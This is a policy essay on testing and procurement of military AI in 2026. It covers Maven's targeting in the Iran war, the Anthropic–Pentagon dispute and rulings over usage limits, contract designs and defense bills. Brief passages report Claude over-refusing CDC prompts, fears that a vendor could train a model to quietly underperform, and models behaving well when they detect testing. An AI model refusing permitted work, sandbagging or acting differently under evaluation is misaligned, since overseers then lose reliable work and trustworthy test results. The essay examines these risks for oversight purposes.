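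The retesting rule conflicts with monthly updates. A weapon that relied on a new commercial model every month would need new tests every month to show that its safety features still worked. The Pentagon could relax the rule, exempt small changes, or update weapons less often than office software. Updating weapons less often would keep the protection, and few weapons need a new language model every month.

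Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump ordered the update, worried that a 90-day deadline left too little time to analyse the risks. He also argued that if an autonomous weapon killed an ally's civilians, the ally might withdraw the bases or overflight permission that American forces rely on. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. If he is right, a fault can do far more harm than the deaths in one incident, so longer testing would be worthwhile even when delay has serious drawbacks.

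Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. His questions covered safeguards against friendly fire, what the Pentagon had told allies, and whether the group that develops autonomous weapons had its own staff to analyse civilian harm. He had received no reply when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week.

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the previous update as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritize reliable weapons, and that the existing text was written to adapt to new technology. His trust has some basis, because commanders do not want weapons that attack their own troops. But the commanders who depend on a weapon are usually not the officials under pressure to deliver it, and the Army kept buying the Sergeant York despite its own testers' results.

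It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from early September, noted that the deadline fell that week. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress should learn of an update even if the public does not. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a House defense bill that would also require the Pentagon to update the directive, so the next version may not last long.

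The update's effect on testing depends heavily on which systems it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them. A definition can matter more than any test rule, because a system outside it is exempt from every test the directive requires. The most important example is software that recommends targets to a human officer. Because it does not attack anything itself, the directive's tests for autonomous weapons largely do not apply to it, even if the officer approves nearly everything it recommends.

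### The October contract guidance

On 20 October the Pentagon issued guidance for officials who buy AI. The guidance carries out a 2025 executive order against "woke AI", according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The order requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts, to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid ideological bias. Compliance is mandatory, but officials can adapt the wording to the purchase and its level of risk.

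The guidance contains three templates. Officials use the first to choose what a vendor must disclose, the second to tell bidders which documents to supply, and the third to put the requirements into the contract. A company that sells a tool built on another firm's model may have less to disclose than the model's developer. Harper describes no requirement for safety tests.

Some of this still overlaps with reliability. A model that admits when its information is incomplete is safer for an intelligence analyst than one that invents an answer. But a vendor's documents can show only what the vendor did and found. An official who reads that a model acknowledges uncertainty does not know how often it does so when an analyst asks about a damaged bridge at night.

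The guidance also weakens the case that safety requirements would be too cumbersome for fast purchases. The Pentagon has written standard terms that require bidders to supply documents about their models, and it considers this compatible with its timetable. Officials could use the same templates to request a model's test results, known failures and changes since the last version. Together with the January strategy, the guidance gives vendors strong reasons to deliver quickly and document neutrality, but neither document requires a demonstrated failure rate, which vendors will notice when deciding where to assign their engineers.

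### Maven in the Iran campaign

The US military used some of this software on a very large scale in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video and is now a Palantir system that combines many kinds of data to help staff find and manage targets. Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes over 38 days. NOTUS describes the first day's figure as attacks, not targets. The difference is important because officers can reject a target that the software recommends.

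Defending the Pentagon, an official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. The official attributed this principle to Directive 3000.09, but the directive's 2023 text is looser. It requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always mean that a person approves each attack.

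Human review can catch many of the software's errors if reviewers have enough time. Suppose officers spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets. That takes 500 hours, or one 12-hour shift for about 42 people. Citing a book on Maven, Kane and Chaudhry give a later rate of 5,000 targets in a day. At that rate, the same 42 people would have six minutes for each target. They might still do well if most targets were tanks in open country, but not if many were buildings whose use had changed.

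Testing should therefore cover the officers and the software together, at wartime speed. To show that fewer than 1 in 500 approved targets were wrong, the Pentagon would need about 1,500 independent trials without an error. The figures from Iran cover targets and strikes but include no error rate, so they show Maven's speed but not its accuracy. They are evidence against Kane and Chaudhry's prediction that operators will avoid a poorly tested model. Heavy use could mean that operators had good reason to trust the system, or that they trusted it too much.

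In the early days of the war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility. NOTUS reports that the data was apparently out of date. The report does not link the strike to shortened testing or establish that Claude recommended the target. Outdated data could have caused the same mistake without AI.

More tests of the model alone might not have prevented the strike, because a model can read a record correctly and still recommend the wrong building if the record is wrong. A test of the whole system could include some outdated records and measure how often the software or the officers caught them. Knowing whether anyone ran such a test on Maven would help connect the strike to a testing decision or rule out the connection.

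The January strategy is unlikely to have caused any shortfall in Maven's original testing, because Maven was years old by then and Palantir had offered Claude to defence users since late 2024. The strategy could have affected later updates, but proving that would require knowing which version was in use, which tests officials had shortened or waived for that version, and whether the full tests would have exposed the fault. The Senate's defence bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS. To get answers about systems like Maven, lawmakers would need to extend that duty to software that recommends targets.

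## Vendor usage limits as a condition of sale

US Central Command used Claude models through Maven under Anthropic's usage policy, which barred the military from using them for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to remove both limits. Unlike a testing standard, which sets the evidence a buyer needs before using a system for a particular job, a usage limit rules the job out even if the buyer has tested the system for it.

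A usage limit can protect a safety margin. Suppose the Army's drone software has completed 100 trials without a failure, so its demonstrated reliability is about 97%. Sorting stored video requires 95%, and choosing targets without human approval requires 99.9%. The margin is 2 percentage points for the first job and minus 2.9 for the second. A usage limit that forbids the second job keeps the software in the job where its margin is positive, even if the Army never runs another test. Dropping the limit wouldn't change the software's reliability. The Army could still decline to use it for targeting, or test it further first, but the contract would no longer require either.

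### What the "any lawful use" clause changes

On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that he wanted models free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. A vendor that accepts the clause gives up the right to forbid lawful uses.

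The clause moves decisions about acceptable risk from the vendor to the buyer. The buyer knows more about the mission and the danger of waiting, while the vendor knows more about how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail. Suppose each wrongly approves 20% of unready uses and wrongly rejects 10% of ready ones. If their mistakes are independent, requiring both to approve a use cuts wrong approvals to 4% but raises wrong rejections to 19%. Requiring both approvals is therefore worth the extra wrong rejections when a wrong approval could kill civilians, but usually not when it would only waste a few hours of an analyst's time.

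"Lawful" is also a loose standard for reliability. The law of war forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires precautions, but it sets no maximum failure rate for software. The more specific requirements, such as the tests in Directive 3000.09, are largely Pentagon policy, so a vendor that accepts the clause relies on rules its customer can often rewrite or waive.

### How the dispute unfolded

Much of the correspondence became public through a lawsuit. The fullest account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which relies mainly on facts neither side disputed.

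American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than its commercial customers, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always kept the two limits. The Pentagon did not seem to mind them. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then one of the four frontier agreements of 2025.

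That autumn the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its whole staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the same two. From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Michael's office also runs the Barrier Removal Board.

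Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was treating Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

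Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Central Command was still using Claude when the war with Iran began the following day.

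Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two supply chain security laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. The designation was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

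### The court rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under the two laws go to different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in California | Temporarily blocked the President's order, Hegseth's ban and the designation under the 2010 law |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
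| 27 August | District court in California | Ruled the measures before it unlawful |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it trusted the company. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a different vendor.

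The appeals court was more deferential. In April its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under the contract (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

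On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic's other business, although Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

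The Pentagon has also gone ahead with replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September the department was preparing to move all classified AI work to other models by October. Officials had about seven months from Trump's order to gather new test evidence for every classified use. That is much longer than the 30 days they want for routine updates, but the deadline came from the dispute, not from an estimate of how much testing the new models needed.

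### Anthropic's argument about reliability

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons concerned safety margins. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits were based on the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations.

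There is some reason to believe him, because vendors rarely tell a large customer that their product is not good enough. But refusing also brought Anthropic favourable publicity, and Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations. Lin's account of the emails includes no measured failure rate for the disputed uses, so an outsider cannot tell how far Claude fell below the required standard.

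The limit on surveillance rests mostly on Amodei's argument that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That would be true even if Claude never made an error, and a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective. He did raise one concern about reliability, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". Better test results could eventually resolve its objection to autonomous weapons, but not most of its objection to surveillance.

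### The government's argument about control

The government holds that elected leaders and the officers under them decide how to use force, within the law. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, who also know little about a given military operation. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

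Even so, someone has to interpret a usage limit. Suppose analysts capture a foreign intelligence service's files and find messages from 50,000 Americans in them. Searching the files with Claude might count as mass surveillance, and a commander who was unsure would have to ask the vendor or give up the search. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but if Michael's account is right, having to call the company during an operation would be a serious drawback.

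The government also treated the vendor as a reliability risk. To a commander, software that refuses a legitimate request has failed, whatever the reason. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a military unit might not have time to wait for a fix. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a "mission-critical AI vendor" keeps control over lawful uses. A legal analysis in Lawfare criticised the designation but accepted that, from the government's point of view, Claude raised concerns about vendor reliability.

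This concern is weak for a model already in use, because Anthropic cannot access it, but stronger for the next version, which the company could train to refuse certain work or do it badly. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, but a short test could easily miss a change that harmed performance on only one task in 500.

But a test that cannot detect deliberate sabotage also cannot detect an accidental fault with the same effects, and every vendor has accidents. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box". Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons for much the same reason. Unpredictability is therefore a much stronger argument for testing every vendor's models more thoroughly than for a contract clause that doesn't change how they behave.

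### What rival companies accepted

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They agreed to deploy their technology "for lawful operational use". Several of them mainly sell chips or cloud computing, so the eight are not interchangeable replacements for Claude.

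A company can accept that wording and still build safeguards into its product. OpenAI said its February agreement allowed all lawful purposes, but that its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls, and that its security-cleared staff would stay involved. OpenAI also said the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The weapons limit is narrower than Anthropic's because it depends on what the government already requires.

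In a memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". His opinion should carry less weight because he had just lost the work to OpenAI. Testers could check his claim by sending the deployed system forbidden requests and counting how many get through.

Anthropic had almost no technical means of enforcing its own limits. The government version of Claude recorded risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic could not see them, and the monitoring could not block anything. Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon to keep its word. By contrast, a cloud filter run by the vendor can refuse a request in the middle of an operation, which is close to what Michael said he feared from Anthropic. If the Pentagon's main concern had been a vendor's control over fielded systems, Anthropic's arrangement should have worried it less than OpenAI's.

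Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, may expose this problem. It says vendors must not be able to block or disable a system, and officials could read that as a ban on cloud filters that a vendor controls, even when those filters are the main safeguard the vendor kept.

### The termination provision in NSPM-11

The same memorandum directs the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with AI companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this provision as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

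An agency that changes its mind can end the contract "for convenience" and normally pays for the work done so far, but if it holds the vendor at fault, it can terminate "for default" and usually charge the vendor the extra cost of a replacement. Suppose an agency has $40 million of work left on a contract and has to pay another company $55 million to finish it. A vendor terminated for default could owe the $15 million difference, and would also have a bad mark on its record when it next bid. Under an other transaction agreement, the vendor's exposure would depend on what it had negotiated.

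The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" suggest that one refusal in a negotiation would not be enough. A vendor that openly states a limit and offers to help its customer switch suppliers, as Amodei did, also has a good argument that it has not defaulted. But a company deciding whether to ask for a limit cannot know how officials will interpret the provision, and that uncertainty alone may discourage it from asking.

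The provision could in principle protect testing too. The memorandum's policies include reliability, so agencies could use the provision against a vendor whose models keep failing.

Vendors' limits also matter more now that the memorandum has cancelled the Biden administration's guidance, which prohibited certain uses. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum contains no equivalent. The replacement policy Trump ordered could restore some of those prohibitions. Unless it does, an "any lawful use" clause removes the vendor's list of forbidden uses after the government has already cancelled the one in the Biden guidance.

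### Competition or one powerful buyer

Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to insist on its terms. Hegseth cited the other vendors when he gave Anthropic its deadline, and OpenAI had an agreement within hours of the break. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, settle for a weaker model or use legal compulsion. But competition law restricts joint refusals to sell, so the companies could not easily have agreed to do this. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but in a personal capacity.

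The buyer's power explains other parts of the story better than competition between sellers does. Hegseth required the clause in every AI contract, so companies could not compete by offering to accept it. The threat to use the Defense Production Act would have worked even against a company with no rivals.

The sums also suggest that the buyer's power was the larger pressure. Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million over two years. The company estimated that the wider measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic made the estimate for its own lawsuit, and the $200 million leaves out larger orders that might have followed. Still, losing an ordinary competition does not put a company's sales to unrelated customers at risk.

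It is also unclear how many limits the rivals gave up. If Hegseth was right that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, some may have had no such limits to give up. In that case, the main effect was on which companies got the work, as in Carril and colleagues' study of smaller Pentagon contracts. Anthropic is the clearest case of a company weakening its own terms. It agreed to drop most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Claude was then the only frontier model on the most highly classified networks, so the Pentagon's demand explains this better than a rival's offer does.

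The September ruling probably strengthens the buyer further. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. A vendor that wants to keep a usage limit now has to consider the risk of exclusion as well as that of losing the sale.

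Whether this reduces safety margins depends on how the Pentagon chooses among the uses that vendors used to forbid. If it tested each use against a demanding standard and rejected those that fell short, it would protect troops and civilians at least as well as a vendor's promise does. A draft Senate defence bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against adversaries who adapt. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut DOT&E's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association, so the office could have far less money to test those uses.

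## Contract terms and laws that protect testing

A buyer can keep companies competing and still make testing worthwhile for them. In the two-firm example, a company tests only if skipping the week of testing would cost it at least $2 million, but skipping it costs $0.5 million. A useful contract term raises the cost of skipping it or reduces what a company gives up by testing.

### Safety before price

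The simplest such term is a pass mark. The buyer tests every finalist against a fixed safety standard, rejects those that fail, however good their demonstrations, and only then compares price and performance. Suppose a company that does the week of testing always passes, while one that skips it has a 7% chance of failing. In the two-firm example, testing is then more profitable whatever the rival does, even if liability stays at $0.5 million.

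To show a failure rate below 1 in 100, the buyer could require 299 trials without a failure. But that test would reject a system whose true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 about a quarter of the time. Running 473 trials and allowing one failure is just as strict with a borderline system and passes the better one about 92% of the time. The extra trials are probably worth paying for, because a wrongly rejected company may file a protest, which GAO has up to 100 days to decide.

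Repeated attempts can make a good test unreliable. A system that fails once in 100 trials has about a 5% chance of passing by luck on one attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The buyer should therefore limit attempts and use new test items each time.

A pass mark also works only for what the buyer can describe. American officials have long used a version called "lowest price technically acceptable", but it did not prevent the extra overruns that Carril and colleagues found in purchases that were hard to specify. A company that expects to pass also has no reason to do better.

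Scoring robustness above the pass mark gives a company a reason to keep testing. If credit for robustness wins back four of the five percentage points that a company loses by testing when its competitors don't, the liability needed to keep it testing falls from $2 million to $0.4 million. The Italian utility's suppliers responded strongly when safety began to count towards future awards, which is some evidence that companies react to this kind of credit.

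However, a score lets companies trade one quality for another. If robustness is worth 10 points out of 100 and price is worth 40, a company whose product has no robustness can make up the lost points with a low bid. The buyer should therefore apply the pass mark before scoring bids. Companies will also tune their products to any robustness test they have seen, as they do with prize scores, so the buyer needs to keep some of the test secret.

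### Who pays for the tests and who runs them

The best objection to strict testing is that it may exclude small firms. If a proper set of tests costs $1 million, a large AI developer can easily afford it, but a start-up hoping for a $5 million order will probably not bid. The buyer can pay for the tests instead. Testing five finalists at $1 million each would add 2.5% to the cost of a $200 million contract, but it would double the cost of the $5 million order. For small orders, the buyer would therefore have to test fewer finalists or share one set of tests across many purchases.

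Reimbursing a company for its engineers' wages during testing does not by itself solve the two-firm problem, because the company still loses a week of work on its demonstration. The buyer could instead require every company to submit its demonstration version on the same day, then pay for a week of testing. No company could then use that week to improve its demonstration, but a company could still spend it on gentle tests that find nothing.

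Testers have less reason to be lenient when the buyer, rather than the vendor, chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from a pollution-control experiment that the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. It took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Auditors under this ordinary system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution.

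An AI buyer could copy all three parts of that design. Rechecking would be the hardest to copy, because a second team can measure the same chimney but may not think of the same weaknesses in a model. The buyer could instead plant known faults in a test version of the system and count how many the evaluators find. Evaluators chosen by the government can also be biased if they work for the office that is waiting for the product.

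Secrecy makes outside testing awkward but still possible. A developer will not want strangers to copy its model, and the military will not want to show a company its plans. If the military runs the model on a secure government computer, testers can enter classified questions without the company seeing them, and they cannot copy the model. But testers who see only the model's answers may not notice if it behaves well because the questions look like a test.

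### Terms that apply after the award

The buyer can order a small batch first and keep an option on the rest, which it exercises only if the product passes an independent test. Suppose the option carries $16 million of the $20 million profit in the two-firm example. If skipping the week of testing makes the product ten percentage points more likely to fail that test, skipping costs the winner another $1.6 million on average. Added to the existing $0.5 million, that is just enough to keep both companies testing.

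A test requirement works only if the buyer is willing to withhold the order. The Army kept producing the Sergeant York while its reliability was in doubt. Options also usually expire, so if the tests run late, an official may have to choose between ordering an untested product and losing a good price. The supplier has no reason to speed up the tests. A clause that extends the option by a day for each day the tests are late would remove the pressure to order before they finish, but the supplier would ask for a higher price because it has to hold that price for longer.

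Software contracts also need a term for updates, since the supplier may replace a version within a month of its passing the tests. The contract can require each new version to pass before it is used, and require the supplier to keep the old version available. A company then gains less by rushing out a poorly tested update.

Requiring a full retest for every update may lead companies to release fewer updates, including ones that fix faults. If each retest costs the supplier $200,000, monthly updates cost $2.4 million a year to retest and quarterly updates cost $800,000. With quarterly updates, however, a known fault may stay in service for three months. Lighter tests for small changes would help, but suppliers would have an incentive to call every change small. The buyer can avoid that dispute by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and requiring a full retest if more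 than 2% of the answers differ. Some dangerous updates would still avoid a full retest because they change answers only in rare cases.

Finally, the contract can make the supplier pay for faults that appear later. This is the most direct way to penalize cutting tests, but it is weak when failures are rare. In the two-firm example, skipping the testing adds one percentage point to the chance of a failure, so the company would have to owe $200 million for that failure for liability alone to reach the $2 million threshold. A start-up worth $30 million cannot pay that, so skipping the testing adds at most $0.3 million to its expected liability. Requiring insurance would help in principle, but insurers have few past failures of military AI systems on which to base their prices, and they would probably charge small firms the most.

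The law weakens suppliers' liability further. Under the standard inspection clause for American government supplies, the government loses most of its claims once it accepts a product, but it can still claim for hidden faults. An AI supplier could still argue that poor performance in snow is not a fault if the contract never mentioned snow. In an "other transaction" agreement, officials would have to negotiate even the right to claim for hidden faults.

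Injured soldiers and their families face a higher barrier. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned after a crash blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable under state law for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, but not to look for others.

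Liability is most useful as a supplement to testing. A company will respond more to a modest penalty it has a one-in-ten chance of paying than to an enormous one it never expects to face.

### What the fiscal 2026 act requires

Congress can require some of these terms by statute, which the Pentagon's waiver board cannot set aside. In the fiscal 2026 defense act, Congress ordered the Pentagon to work out how to assess AI models but let it decide most of the content. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the main duties.

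| Duty | Section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1533 | 1 June 2026 |
| Update Congress on security rules for AI contractors | 1513 | 16 June 2026 |
| Report to Congress on policy for advanced AI | 1535 | 31 January 2027 |
| Finish a standard framework for assessing models | 1533 | 1 June 2027 |
| Assess the major AI systems in use | 1533 | 1 January 2028 |
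| Tell Congress about a waiver of the autonomous weapons directive | 1061 | Within 30 days of each waiver |

The framework under section 1533 must include performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, and the depth of an assessment is supposed to depend on the risk of the particular use. This is sensible, because a model that is safe for summarising reports may be unsafe for choosing targets. But Congress set no performance threshold. Basumallik and colleagues consider this understandable, since a number written into law could soon be out of date. They would still have liked more guidance on terms such as "use case-based risk".

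The timetable is a bigger weakness. The first assessments of major systems are not due until almost two years after the January strategy set its 30-day goal. The Pentagon will have replaced some of its 2026 models before anyone has to assess them. The team's leader is the Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office is also responsible for getting new models to users quickly.

The act also requires a major system to have at least 500 users a year, and it excludes systems used only for research and testing. A chatbot that drafts emails for thousands of staff would qualify, but a planning tool that 40 officers use to choose targets would not, even though one of its mistakes could be far worse. The framework might still apply to systems with fewer users, but the assessment deadline does not.

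Section 1513 comes closer to a contract term. It requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI, covering threats such as data poisoning and tampering, and then to apply them to contractors through its purchasing regulations or "other similar action". Officials must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI down, so delay is at least only one consideration among several, whereas Hegseth had largely decided in favour of speed in his strategy. The section concerns attacks and theft, though, so a model could meet every standard and still fail in operating conditions such as fog.

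Waiver notices under section 1061 must explain in unclassified form what the weapon is, why the Pentagon waived the review and how long the waiver should last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if it extends a waiver beyond the expected date. The notice requirement covers only the autonomous weapons directive, so section 1061 does not require the waiver board to tell anyone if it drops a test for software that recommends targets.

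### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which would make large AI suppliers report their own problems. According to Vincent, it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The Pentagon would have 180 days to write the regulations.

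Companies would have to disclose their security measures, who has access to their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and any past cases of a model evading its safeguards or acting without being asked. At least every 90 days, they would certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report security incidents, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour within seven days. The seven days would start when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company that took two months to reach that conclusion would apparently still be on time.

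The $100 million minimum deals with much of the objection about small firms. It could also miss developers whose models reach the military inside other companies' products, since they may have no large Pentagon contracts of their own.

The bill requires reporting but sets no testing standard, and its guidance for companies would be voluntary. This is a serious limitation because a company can report only the faults it has found, so a reporting duty can discourage it from looking. Suppose another week of testing has a 20% chance of finding a material vulnerability, and reporting one would cost the company $5 million in lost orders. Testing would then cost an average of $1 million in lost orders, while leaving the fault alone would cost $0.5 million, the figure from the two-firm example. The company would do better not to test, even before counting the lost demonstration work.

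The Pentagon could reduce this problem by rewarding companies for reporting faults promptly and penalising them when its own testers find faults they had not disclosed. This would require testers, which the bill does not provide. The Pentagon would also have to protect the reports, since details of unrepaired weaknesses in military AI would be very useful to an enemy.

Even so, officials could learn from the reports about incidents they may never hear of at present. If a company disclosed that its model had evaded a safeguard, officials could add that case to their tests and check whether other suppliers' models did the same.

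A week after the bill became public, two other senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, sent a letter urging the administration to supply the missing part by setting federal AI safety standards and requiring independent testing, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). The letter has no legal force.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

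The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 would write the review process in the autonomous weapons directive into law, so the Pentagon could no longer change it alone. The committee says the provision applies to "AI capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. Depending on how the final text defines that phrase, the provision could cover software that recommends targets, which the directive largely leaves out.

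According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would need to let operators supervise and stop them, have a fail-safe that allows manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. Those records would greatly help testers tell whether the software struck the right vehicle for the wrong reason. The bill also specifies testing criteria and makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that systems are "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", though someone must still decide how many failures are acceptable.

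The bill would also create a central repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents and reveal many of the same faults. The repository would record failures but not successes, the reverse of Ukraine's strike videos, so units would also have to report how often they used each system.

These provisions have some support in both parties. They largely follow a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into its draft. Under the same draft, the Pentagon would also have to deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", with security standards for them, so the committee has not put testing ahead of speed.

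The House has put more emphasis on getting AI into use, including through a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The framework's effect on safety would depend on whether it sets the tests a model must pass as well as a deadline for officials to release it. A deadline without required tests would add to the pressure already in the January strategy. Setting both could speed up approval because companies would know in advance what evidence to provide.

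The House bill would give the Pentagon a year to update its directive on autonomous weapons and would require procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force. Basumallik and colleagues describe the Senate's version as much more detailed. Field (2026) finds a similar pattern across the two bills in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, where the House is friendlier to industry and the Senate is sometimes more rigid. The Senate's bill also restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, which may speed up late reports more than another deadline would.

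A proposal in the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI PRINT FINAL* would address testing delays without weakening any test. It includes a central list of test facilities nationwide, including private and university ones, and would allow new regional test hubs. A program waiting four months for a range would save more time by finding another range than by shortening a two-week trial.

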